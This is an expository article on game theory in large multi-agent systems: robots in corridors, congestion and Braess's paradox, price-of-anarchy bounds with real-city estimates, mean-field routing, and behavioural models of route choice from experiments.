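# Game theory and behaviour in large multi-agent systems: traffic, robot teams, shared resources and supply chains

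## Treating fleets, robot teams and supply chains as games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Engineers and economists apply it to systems with thousands of participants, such as city traffic, ride-hailing and driverless taxi fleets, teams of warehouse robots, and supply chains. No one controls the whole system. Each driver, vehicle, robot, company or program is an agent, meaning that it makes its own decisions. An agent usually knows little about the rest of the system, but its decisions affect the others. For example, drivers who each pick the quickest road can congest it, and companies that each order a prudent reserve can overwhelm a factory with orders.

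Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, lists four things an analyst must specify to turn such a system into a game: the agents, the actions open to each, the cost or benefit to each agent of every combination of actions, and a notion of equilibrium, meaning a view about what outcome to expect. Başar, Hayakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative Paradigms for Game-Theoretic Control of Socio-Technical Systems*, put equal weight on information, since an agent can only act on what it observes.

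### Three systems written as games

Transport researchers often test their methods on a road network from Sioux Falls, with 76 road sections. Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021), in *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, simulated 7,000 vehicles crossing it from one junction to another and 7,000 more setting off the opposite way at the same moment. Each vehicle is an agent that chooses its next road section when it reaches the end of the current one. The choice can depend on the time and the vehicle's own position and destination, but not on where the other vehicles are. Each vehicle tries to minimise its travel time, and the time a section takes depends on how many vehicles are on it when the vehicle enters.

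In *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023) studied robots that meet at close quarters in doorways, hallways and corridor crossings. They used small race cars, a wheeled robot and the four-legged Spot. Each robot chooses its own movements from moment to moment. It sees only part of its surroundings, exchanges no messages and pursues its own objective. A bad encounter delays the robot, stops it or forces it to detour.

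A supply chain might consist of a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Every week, the first three each decide how many crates of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the brewery decides how many to brew. Each company sees its own stock and the orders it receives, but only the shop sees what drinkers buy. Deliveries take time. A company pays to store crates it cannot sell, and loses money on lost or late sales when it runs out.

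### Two robots in a corridor

A corridor too narrow for two robots to pass is about the smallest game that shows the main ideas. It is also a standard test: in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), each robot must decide beforehand whether to enter, or be ready to back out again. Suppose the delays, in minutes, are these:

| | Robot B advances | Robot B waits |
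|---|---|---|
| **Robot A advances** | A loses 10, B loses 10 | A loses 0, B loses 1 |
| **Robot A waits** | A loses 1, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

Each entry is a payoff, which is what an agent gains or loses from the combined choices of all agents. The payoffs here are costs, as in most work on traffic and supply chains.

If B is going to wait, A does best to advance, losing 0 instead of 3. If A is going to advance, B does best to wait, losing 1 instead of 10. "A first" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. By the same reasoning, so is "B first". Either would work as a convention, but nothing in the table favours one over the other.

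Suppose the robots cannot tell who should go first, and each advances at random with probability p. A robot that advances loses 10 minutes if the other also advances, so it expects to lose 10p. A robot that waits loses 1 minute if the other advances and 3 if it does not, so it expects to lose p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Neither robot has a reason to change when the two expected losses are equal, which happens at p = 1/4. This is a third equilibrium, a mixed one, in which each robot expects to lose 2.5 minutes. On average, both robots wait in nine encounters out of sixteen, both advance and block the corridor in one, and one advances while the other waits in only six.

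A priority rule does far better. One robot loses no time and the other loses a minute, an average of 0.5 minutes. No pair of choices has a lower total, so this is the system optimum, the set of choices with the lowest total cost (or highest total benefit) across all agents. The price of anarchy is the total at the worst equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. Here the worst equilibrium is random play, which loses 5 minutes in total against 1 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 5. If random play is excluded, it falls to 1 because both conventions are optimal. The figure therefore depends heavily on which equilibria the analyst includes. It is never below 1 when comparing costs and never above 1 when comparing benefits. For road networks, theorists have proved upper limits on it.

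A harsher penalty for a clash would increase the robots' expected loss, because they would spend more time waiting for each other. If a blocked corridor delayed them by 30 minutes instead of 10, each would advance with probability 3/32, and the expected loss would be about 2.8 minutes.

Chandra and colleagues trace deadlocks between robots to symmetry and review the usual ways of breaking it. Random nudges work but waste movement. Right-hand rules do better, though many of them cannot handle more than three robots. Where a hallway is wide enough for two robots, keeping right can add very little delay. In *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026), two robots that met head-on and kept right passed each other in the minimum time, whereas with ordinary shortest-path planning one had to wait for the other to finish its trip.

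Robots can also learn such a convention through training. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), four-legged robots learned to yield to the right although their training objective did not reward coordinated turns. Training does not guarantee this. The robots in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) stalled in a 5-metre single-lane corridor, and at a doorway they yielded to each other and none moved, until a planner gave the robots involved an order in which to pass.

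Even a good convention only helps agents that share it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which two language models steered simulated cars. One had been trained on the US rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian rule of pulling left. They failed to clear the way in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

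Something similar to the corridor problem may already happen on real streets, between cars running different companies' software. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of a social media video, describes driverless taxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla stuck facing one another on a narrow street in Austin. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Tesla repeatedly backed up to make room. One video is thin evidence, and it cannot show how often this happens.

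The owner of the corridor could instead set up a mechanism, a rule that turns agents' choices or reports into allocations and payments. First come, first served is one mechanism, and an auction is another. An auction has an advantage when delays matter more to some robots than to others. Suppose a minute's wait costs one robot's owner $5 and the other's $2. If the corridor's owner asks who is in a greater hurry, both robots' owners will exaggerate. If the higher bidder instead goes first and pays the other's bid, the $5 robot passes first and its owner pays $2, and neither owner can gain by misstating the cost of waiting. Such a mechanism is incentive compatible, meaning that reporting truthfully, or following the rule, is in each agent's interest.

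### How separate decisions go wrong

A coordination failure occurs when separate decisions combine to produce an outcome that is worse for the group than another it could have reached. This can happen even when no one is stupid or malicious. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who blocks a lane while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let the cars behind pass if their drivers could promise not to take the space, but they have no way to do so. It is useful to distinguish several kinds of coordination failure, because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

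Sometimes the equilibrium is inefficient. Suppose two roads connect the same towns. One always takes 20 minutes, and the other takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers on it. Drivers keep moving to the second road until half of them are on it and it also takes 20 minutes. If only a quarter used it, it would take 15 minutes and the average trip would drop to 18.75. Drivers could all get that average by taking turns, but on any day a driver on the slower road could save time by switching. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, call a situation a social dilemma when every actor has an incentive to behave selfishly yet all would be better off if all cooperated. They add that cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups, partly because people who are mostly anonymous to one another cannot easily reward or punish each other's conduct.

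A group can also settle on the worse of several equilibria. Suppose all the robots in a warehouse keep left, but the loading bays are placed so that keeping right would save each robot a minute. No robot gains by switching alone, so they all continue to keep left. This is easier to fix than the problem with the two roads, because once every robot has switched, none gains by switching back, and no toll or penalty has to stay in force. Başar and colleagues point out that the equilibrium a group reaches can depend on how the agents learn, where they start, what they can observe and which agents are connected to each other.

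The agents may also never settle. Suppose each corridor robot always makes the move that would have been best against the other's last move. If both waited last time, both now advance and block each other, so next time both wait, and the cycle repeats forever. Their average loss is 6.5 minutes, far worse than in any of the game's three equilibria. An equilibrium is a point where play could settle, but agents who adapt to one another won't necessarily reach it.

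In a deadlock, agents stop because each holds something another needs. In the classic example, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat, so if they all pick up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on this problem. When all five agents acted simultaneously and without messages, the share of runs that deadlocked ranged from 25% (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for agents that moved at random.

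Those models are no longer current, each figure rests on only 20 or 30 runs, and GPT-5.2's rate is statistically indistinguishable from the random one. The count is also strict, because a run fails as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, even though one of them could still put it down. The results from changing the rules while keeping the same model are more useful. Deadlock among Gemini agents fell from 90% to zero when an instruction had alternate agents reach first for opposite forks, and also when the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move. A single round left it at 87%, which suggests that the agents needed time to revise their plans after hearing everyone else's.

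Supply chains can fail by amplifying small changes in demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 crates of beer a week and likes to hold two weeks' sales in stock. When sales rise to 110, it orders 110 crates to replace what it sold, plus 20 to raise its stock from 200 to 220, making 130. If each supplier mistakes the order it receives for the new level of demand and follows the same rule, the wholesaler orders 190, the distributor orders 370, and the brewery sets out to make 910. No company can see anything wrong with its own order. A week later the shop needs only 110 again, and the swing starts to reverse. Real companies are less mechanical than this, but order swings commonly grow from one company to the next, moving away from the customer, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

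### When there are thousands of agents

The corridor model used one equation. Nobody can solve a game of 14,000 vehicles by working out each vehicle's best reply to all the others. In tests by Cabannes and colleagues, the ordinary method's computing time grew exponentially with the number of vehicles.

Analysts get round this by no longer tracking individuals. A driver cares only about how many vehicles are on the road ahead, so the analyst models each agent as responding to the distribution of the others, here the share of vehicles on each road section at each moment, and treats one agent's own effect on that distribution as zero. The distribution must be the one that results when everybody responds to it. In practice, a computer starts with a guess at the traffic, works out the best routes given that traffic, shifts some vehicles towards them, recalculates the traffic, and repeats until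 the routes and the traffic are consistent.

Mathematicians call this a mean-field game. Let J(a, b) be the expected cost to one vehicle that follows routing plan a while every other vehicle follows plan b. A plan π\* is an equilibrium if J(π\*, π\*) ≤ J(a, π\*) for every alternative a. In road traffic, this is the user equilibrium, in which no driver would arrive sooner by switching routes.

The shortcut loses little accuracy, at least on small networks. Cabannes and colleagues found that the mean-field plan was almost an exact equilibrium once there were more than 20 vehicles on a two-road network, or 30 on one with five sections. Paccagnan proved a related bound for games in which each agent's cost depends on the average choice of all M agents. Under a condition that also makes the equilibrium unique, the gap between the exact equilibrium and the one that ignores each agent's own influence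 on that average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, so a hundred times as many agents makes the bound ten times tighter.

The Sioux Falls result is rougher. After 100 rounds of adjustment, a vehicle could still have saved an average of 1.55 time units on a trip of about 27, or close to 6%, by choosing a better route. The researchers also had to measure this saving in the mean-field model because they could not compute it for the full game of 14,000 vehicles.

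The mean-field approximation assumes that every agent is too small to affect the whole, which isn't true of a company with a large fleet. In the two-road example, suppose one company runs 80% of the vehicles and wants the lowest average time for them. The independent drivers all take the second road. The company sends only 15% of total traffic there, because every vehicle it adds delays its others. The road then carries 35% of the traffic and takes 17 minutes, whereas a mean-field model would put half the traffic there and predict 20 minutes. Everyone gains in this case, but that depends on the company's share of the traffic. If it ran half the vehicles or fewer, independent drivers would fill any room it left on the second road. The approximation is also unsuitable when an agent faces a few particular others. For example, a robot at a doorway has to respond to the robot opposite, not to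 the average behaviour of all the robots.

### What people do, and where payoffs come from

People often fail to find their best reply, or don't expect others to find theirs, although everything so far assumes both. Paccagnan recalls a classroom puzzle in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50, so the best guess would be about 33. If everyone guessed 33, the best guess would be 22, and so on down. If fractions are allowed, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0; with whole numbers, everyone picking 1 is also an equilibrium. In real classrooms the average is much higher, and a student who plays the equilibrium usually loses.

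Behavioural game theory starts from results like that one. It keeps the agents, actions and payoffs, but replaces perfect calculation with rules fitted to what people do in experiments. One such rule is that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. This matters for policy as well as prediction, because a toll calculated for drivers who always find the fastest route can fail to have the intended effect if many of them stick to the road they know.

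How much a bad outcome can be improved also depends on where the payoffs come from. When the agents are people, the payoffs reflect what they already want. A ride-hailing driver wants to earn well and get home, while the platform, as Paccagnan notes, may want drivers spread across the whole city. The platform cannot change what drivers want, so it has to influence them through pay, prices, information or rules.

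When a team of robots has a single owner, a designer can set the payoffs freely because the robots have no preferences of their own. The designer's task is to give each robot a local score so that the team does well when every robot maximizes its own score. The price of anarchy then becomes a design tool because it limits how bad even the worst equilibrium can be.

Other programs learn their behaviour from a numerical payoff, called a reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in one environment. Each observes part of the situation, acts, receives a reward and gradually shifts towards actions that have earned more. The developer chooses the reward but not the behaviour, and what each agent has learned becomes outdated as the others change their behaviour. The four-legged robots that began yielding right and the robots that stalled at the doorway had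 both learned from rewards.

A single robotaxi can involve all of these. Its owner wants profit, its passengers want a short trip, an engineer turns some of those goals into a score, and training adjusts the driving software to raise that score. If the car doesn't give way in a narrow street, the fault may lie in what the owner wanted, how the engineer expressed it, or what the software learned.

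## Congestion: why each driver's best route can slow everyone

A routing game has a network of roads and a set of drivers who each want to get from one place to another. The travel time on each road rises with the flow of vehicles on it. Each driver chooses a route, and the route's travel time is the sum of the travel times on its roads.

The Nash equilibrium of this game is called the user equilibrium. J. G. Wardrop introduced it in 1952 (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026, *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*). In this equilibrium, all the routes that drivers use between the same two places take equally long, and no unused route between them is faster.

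Total travel time is usually higher than at the system optimum because drivers ignore the delay they cause. Suppose a road takes t(x) minutes when x vehicles use it. A driver who joins it spends t(x) minutes there, but also slows each of the x others by t′(x), the slope of the travel-time curve, which adds x·t′(x) minutes to the total. If drivers counted both their own travel time and the delay they cause others, their separate choices would produce the system optimum, as Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) show in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*.

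### Why one-at-a-time switching ends

Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that drivers who keep switching to quicker routes, one at a time, must eventually reach an equilibrium. His proof uses a single function of everyone's choices. For each road, add the time it would take with one driver on it, the time with two, and so on up to the number n now using it. Then add the results for all roads:

Φ = sum over all roads of [t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n)]

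When a driver switches roads, the old road's sum loses its last term, the time the driver was spending there. The new road's sum gains a term, the time the driver will now spend. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own travel time, which makes the routing game a potential game. Every switch that saves its driver time lowers Φ. There are finitely many ways to distribute the drivers, and none can recur while Φ keeps falling, so the switching must stop. It stops at an equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching.

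The argument fails if many drivers move at once, because together they can make the new road slower than the one they left.

Φ also differs from total travel time. On a road where each driver adds a minute to everyone's trip, four drivers travel for 4 minutes each, or 16 in total, but contribute only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 to Φ. When a driver shortens their own trip by switching routes, Φ falls, but total travel time can rise. For large flows, Φ becomes a sum of integrals, which planners minimise to compute the user equilibrium.

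### Pigou's two roads

An example from the economist Arthur Pigou is an extreme version of the two roads between towns described earlier. One road always takes 1 hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and takes an hour.

If only a share x used it, the average time would be x·x + (1 − x)·1 hours, which is lowest, at 0.75, when x = 1/2. Half the drivers would then take half an hour and the other half would still take an hour. Nobody would be worse off than at equilibrium but, as in the earlier example, the split would not last. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75, or 4/3.

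### Braess's new road

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen everyone's trip. His example had six cars, whose travel time rose from 83 to 92 (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020, *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*).

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either North or South. The roads from Start to North and from South to End are narrow, and the travel time on each, in minutes, is the number of drivers using it divided by 100. The roads from North to End and from Start to South are wide and always take 45 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each narrow road carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, and every trip takes 65 minutes.

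The city then opens a link from North to South that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads, each of which now takes 40 minutes. Every trip takes 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

The link is useful if only some drivers take it. In the system optimum, 500 drivers use the link and 1,750 use each of the old routes. Each narrow road carries 2,250 vehicles and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes and everyone else takes 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. The first driver to use the link saves 25 minutes but adds a hundredth of a minute to 2,000 other trips, or 20 minutes in total. The 500th driver saves 22.5 minutes and adds the same amount to the others' total. After that, each switch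 adds more time than it saves, and the last driver to switch saves 5 minutes but adds 40.

The harm depends on how many people drive:

| Drivers | Minutes per trip without the link | Minutes per trip with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |

With fewer than 3,000 drivers, the narrow roads have spare capacity and the link helps. With more than 9,000, the narrow roads are so slow that nobody uses the link. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 1997 proof by Pas and Principio that, in symmetric networks like this one, the paradox can occur only within such an intermediate range.

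### How bad it can get

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size or shape if each road's travel time is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to flow. It is exactly 4/3 for Pigou's roads and for Braess's network with 4,500 drivers, where total travel time is lowest when no one uses the link.

A short proof starts by freezing every road's travel time at its equilibrium value. Write x for the equilibrium flow on a road and y for its flow in the system optimum. At the frozen times every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers to the optimal flows could not reduce the total:

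sum of x·t(x) ≤ sum of y·t(x)

In reality the times would change to t(y). On a road that lost traffic, using the frozen times overstates the optimum's total travel time by y·[t(x) − t(y)]. If t(x) = ax + b, this equals a·y·(x − y), which is largest when y is half of x. It is then ax²/4, at most a quarter of what the road contributes to the equilibrium total. On roads that gained traffic the term is negative, so it reduces the overstatement. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. This means three quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total, so the ratio of equilibrium to optimal is at most 4/3.

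Steeper travel-time curves allow a larger gap between the average travel time at equilibrium and the best possible average. Suppose Pigou's second road takes x⁴ hours instead of x. Everyone still uses it at equilibrium and takes an hour. But if a third of the drivers took the other road, the rest would need only 0.2 hours, and the average would fall to about 0.465. The ratio of the two averages is 2.15, which is also the upper limit for all networks whose travel times are polynomials of degree four, as in the US Bureau of Public Roads' standard formula. For degrees two and three, the limits are 1.63 and 1.90. The ratio has no upper limit if a road's travel time goes to infinity as it nears capacity (*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, 2025).

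These worst cases depend on unusual roads, such as Pigou's second road, which takes no time when empty and so makes the alternative infinitely longer by comparison. In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) assumed that drivers only consider routes up to twice as long as the shortest, measured by travel time on empty roads. With degree-four travel times, this lowers the limit from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the alternative routes never cross or share a road. In tracking data from Singapore, close to 80% of commuters took routes within that factor of two.

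The price of anarchy also depends on the amount of traffic. For a large class of travel-time functions, it tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic. When traffic is very light, drivers barely delay one another. When it is very heavy, the best available routing is hardly better than selfish routing, so the ratio can be near 1 even when traffic is at a standstill.

### Estimates from real cities

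Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled 246 one-way road sections in Boston and calculated the user equilibrium and the system optimum for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 for a trip across London and 1.28 for one in New York. The researchers calculated these figures from maps, assuming that drivers were in equilibrium, every road had the same speed limit, and all the traffic made the same trip.

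Zhang and colleagues used speeds recorded every minute throughout 2012 on 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds to flows, inferred the trips and travel-time functions that would make those flows an equilibrium, and then computed the routing that would minimize total travel time. For evening traffic in April, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on each of three overlapping highway networks, and on one of them it exceeded 2.2 on some days. A ratio of 1.5 means that optimal routing would cut total travel time by a third. However, the conversion from speed to flow is rough, and the method depends on drivers having been in equilibrium. Some delay with other causes would be attributed to selfish routing.

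In *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), Monnot, Benita and Piliouras used sensors that 15,875 students in Singapore carried for up to four days. The sensors recorded each student's position every 13 seconds. The researchers compared each morning trip to school with the time an online map service gave for the same trip without congestion. The total recorded time was 1.34 times the total congestion-free time. No routing plan can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so 1.34 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy.

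That average includes bus and train passengers, who made up 57% of the sample and had a ratio of 1.18. For students who travelled by car, the ratio was 1.86, which is below the theoretical worst case of 2.15 but does not rule out the estimates from Boston and Massachusetts. The ratio also can't be used to separate the effect of bad routing from that of the number of cars. The study's first version, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), also used the map service's times for heavy traffic and put the overall price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. The revised version kept only the upper limit.

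The same data allow a partial test of whether drivers are in equilibrium. If they are, neighbours who leave for the same school at about the same time, by the same means of transport, should take equally long. Excluding the fastest student in each group, the median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips averaging 29 minutes. But 94% of those who always used the same means of transport also kept to the same route.

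Chance probably explains some of that gap. The researchers could follow 230 groups over several days, and in 113 of them the same student was always the fastest. But the groups averaged fewer than three members, and in a group of two observed twice, chance alone would produce that result half the time. Much of the delay may therefore come from daily variation, and few students may be stuck on a route that is always worse.

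### Evidence for Braess's paradox

The evidence for the best-known street example is old and weak. Moreira and Zverovich repeat a 1970 report that road investments in central Stuttgart had disappointing results until the city closed a cross-street. A before-and-after account like this cannot rule out that traffic improved because fewer people were driving.

Youn and colleagues modelled the closure of each road section in turn. Travel times fell in 6 of 246 closures in Boston, 7 of 217 in London and 12 of 319 in New York. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, cite this work among their evidence that the paradox has occurred in real cities, but the closures were only simulated, and other trips might need those roads. Testing combinations of closures is harder, because the number of combinations doubles with every road. *Bridging the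 user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reports a proof that no efficient method can reliably find and remove the paradox, even approximately.

Theoretical results conflict on how common Braess's paradox is likely to be. In very large random networks, there is almost certainly some set of roads whose removal would speed up traffic at some level of demand. Real roads follow a hierarchy from motorways down to local streets, and Moreira and Zverovich applied such a hierarchy to Braess's five-road network. They prove that the paradox cannot occur if empty-road travel time and sensitivity to traffic grow by the same factor from each class of road to the next one down. This makes sense because motorways are fast and hard to clog, while the narrow roads in Braess's network are fast but easy to clog. When the two factors differed in their simulations, the paradox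 was generally very rare, but the rate depended on the assumed mix of roads, and results for five roads may not hold for a city.

The paradox still occurs when traffic is modelled more realistically. In *The Braess's Paradox in Dynamic Traffic*, Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated individual vehicles on a small grid with stop signs at every junction. Adding a path never increased the number of vehicles getting through, and reduced it when the path was attractive.

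Braess's paradox has also appeared in a physical experiment with ants. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) made 16 colonies move nest, half of them over a network with an extra bridge. The colonies with the bridge took longer per ant because the ants that led the others preferred the shortest path, which was narrow and crowded. Ants in a colony share an interest in a quick move, so the paradox can occur without selfishness, as long as each traveller picks a path without considering the crowding it causes.

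### What better information changes

Real-time information helps a driver avoid an accident or find a shortcut, but it tends to move traffic towards the user equilibrium, which may be worse than the outcome if drivers were uninformed. *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network* (2025) points out that if Pigou's drivers could not tell the two roads apart, they would split evenly and reach the optimum without intending to.

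Ignorance does not always shorten the average trip, however. If the second road took x/2 hours, the average travel time would be lowest, at 0.5 hours, with everyone on that road, and an even split would raise it to 0.625 hours.

Bittihn and Schadschneider tested whether information removes Braess's paradox. They simulated individual cars that chose routes based on either their own past trips or predictions like those of a navigation app. With either kind of information, the cars settled into the user equilibrium, even when the new road had made that equilibrium slower. When an app shows every driver the quickest route, no driver has a reason to avoid the new road.

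### Who loses

An average travel time can hide large differences between people who start in different places. Suppose a few people live at South in Braess's network and can reach End only by the narrow road. When 2,000 others drive from Start, the new link cuts those drivers' trips from 55 minutes to 40 but doubles the South residents' trip from 10 minutes to 20.

The system optimum can also be unfair. With 4,000 drivers, the best use of the link gives 500 of them a 45-minute trip and the other 3,500 a longer trip than they had before it opened. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, propose centrally assigned routes that limit both total travel time and how much one traveller would gain from swapping routes with another.

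Adding up minutes also assumes that a minute matters equally to everyone. In a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows that the toll with the highest measured inefficiency depends on how the analyst compares different groups' losses.

Differences in learning speed can leave one group of drivers better off than another, even when their routes are equally good. Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, who learned by trial and error. In a symmetric version of Braess's network, adding a zero-cost link raised the total equilibrium cost from 300 to 400, and both groups lost equally. When one group learned faster, its trips became shorter than the other group's, but the total cost was about the same as when both learned at the same speed.

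They also modelled the Amsterdam metro. At equilibrium, the North–South line that opened in 2018 cut the total cost from 9,700 to 7,349 and halved the gap between commuters from the west and the east. But if commuters from the east learned faster, those from the west stayed worse off than at equilibrium. When another, hypothetical line was added, some combinations of learning speeds kept the system permanently inefficient.

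The researchers suggest that poorer commuters adapt more slowly because they have less time and money to experiment, but they did not measure this in Amsterdam. Each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, about 40 years of working-day commutes, and real networks and populations would change long before then. The losses while people are still adapting may therefore matter more than the simulation's final outcome.

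## How people and language models choose routes in experiments

At user equilibrium, every driver has found a quickest route, but real drivers misjudge travel times, keep to roads they know and try to guess what others will do. Behavioural game theorists describe these habits with formulas, which researchers test by paying volunteers to choose repeatedly between imaginary roads.

### Choosing better routes more often

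The quantal response model puts numbers on the tendency, mentioned earlier, to favour better options without always choosing the best. If option i has payoff u(i), a person picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(λ·u(i)) / sum over all options j of exp(λ·u(j))

The number λ measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Transport researchers call this logit choice and usually take the payoff to be minus the travel time. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In route choice, it is a state in which people's choice probabilities produce travel times that lead them to choose with those same probabilities.

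Pigou's two roads, where one takes an hour and the other takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, give the equation

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − x)))

A few solutions:

| λ | Share on the variable road | Average trip (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.90 |
| No errors | 100% | 1.00 |

Errors help here because perfect choosers overload the variable road, and every mistake takes a driver off it. But this result depends on Pigou's roads. In the variant described earlier, where the second road takes x/2 hours, the average trip is shortest when everyone uses that road. Perfect choosers would all do so, but at λ = 1 only 66% of drivers would, and the average would rise from 0.5 hours to 0.56. Errors can shorten the average trip only if the equilibrium is inefficient and they shift traffic in the right direction.

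### Thinking a few steps ahead

Level-k models describe how far people reason about one another. A level-0 player ignores the others and chooses at random or by a simple rule. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In the guessing game described earlier, a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22.

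In a cognitive hierarchy, each player expects the others to be a mixture of players at all lower levels of reasoning. In *Uncertain Congestion Games with Assorted Human Agent Populations*, Ahmed, Varakantham and Cheng describe the usual version, in which the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)·τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. They combine it with quantal response to model taxi drivers who reason to different depths and make errors.

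In a game from *Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007), 18 people choose between a main road and a side road. A trip takes 6 + 2n time units on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people using that road. At equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units.

Suppose τ is 1.5. Level-0 players split evenly between the two roads. Level-1 players expect everyone to do this, so they take the main road, which would then be quicker. Level-2 players expect about 80% of the others to be on the main road, so they take the side road. Players at level 3 and above expect a more even split and take the main road. About 11.5 people end up on the main road and 6.5 on the side road. The result is nearly the same when τ is 1 or 2. A group can therefore come close to equilibrium even if none of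 its members has worked it out.

### Learning from past payoffs, and following the crowd

Other models assume that people repeat what has worked. In the payoff-sum model that Selten and colleagues used, a player keeps a score for each option and picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total score. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the score of the chosen option. If the payoff is negative, the player instead adds its absolute value to the scores of the other options.

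Suppose a player starts with a score of 4 for the main road and 3 for the side road. The player takes the main road with probability 4/7, or 57%. If the player takes it and receives a payoff of 10, its score rises to 14 and the probability of taking it again rises to 14/17, or 82%. Later payoffs change behaviour less because the scores are already large.

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some people follow the majority and the rest choose their best reply. Suppose 60% of drivers on Pigou's roads herd. If they all start on the one-hour road, they stay there, the other 40% take the variable road in 0.4 hours, and the average trip is 0.76 hours. If they all start on the variable road, everyone ends up on it and takes an hour. Herding thus adds equilibria, some better and some worse, and where the drivers start can determine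 which one they reach.

### Eighteen students and two roads

Selten and colleagues had students play their two-road game for money in 12 sessions of 200 rounds each. The system optimum, with 11 people on the main road and 7 on the side road, lowers total travel time only from 540 units at equilibrium to 539. The experiment therefore tests whether people can spread themselves across the roads, rather than how much travel time selfish routing adds.

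Subjects spread themselves almost perfectly on average. The mean number on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where they saw only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they also saw the other road's. But in every session the number kept fluctuating to the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94. The sessions lasted 200 rounds, which should have been enough to reveal any tendency to settle.

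When subjects were shown the travel times on both roads, the standard deviation fell slightly, from 1.78 to 1.67, and the number of people changing road each round fell from 4.8 to 4.3. The researchers suggest this was because subjects no longer had to try the other road to find out how long it took. Average payoffs in a 2003 working paper by Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, correspond to trips of 30.9 units without the extra information and 30.8 with it, against 30 at equilibrium.

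Almost all of that lost time comes from the fluctuations, so a group can match the equilibrium on average and still lose time. If the number on the side road has variance v around 6, the average trip takes 5v/18 units longer, or 0.88 units for a standard deviation of 1.78.

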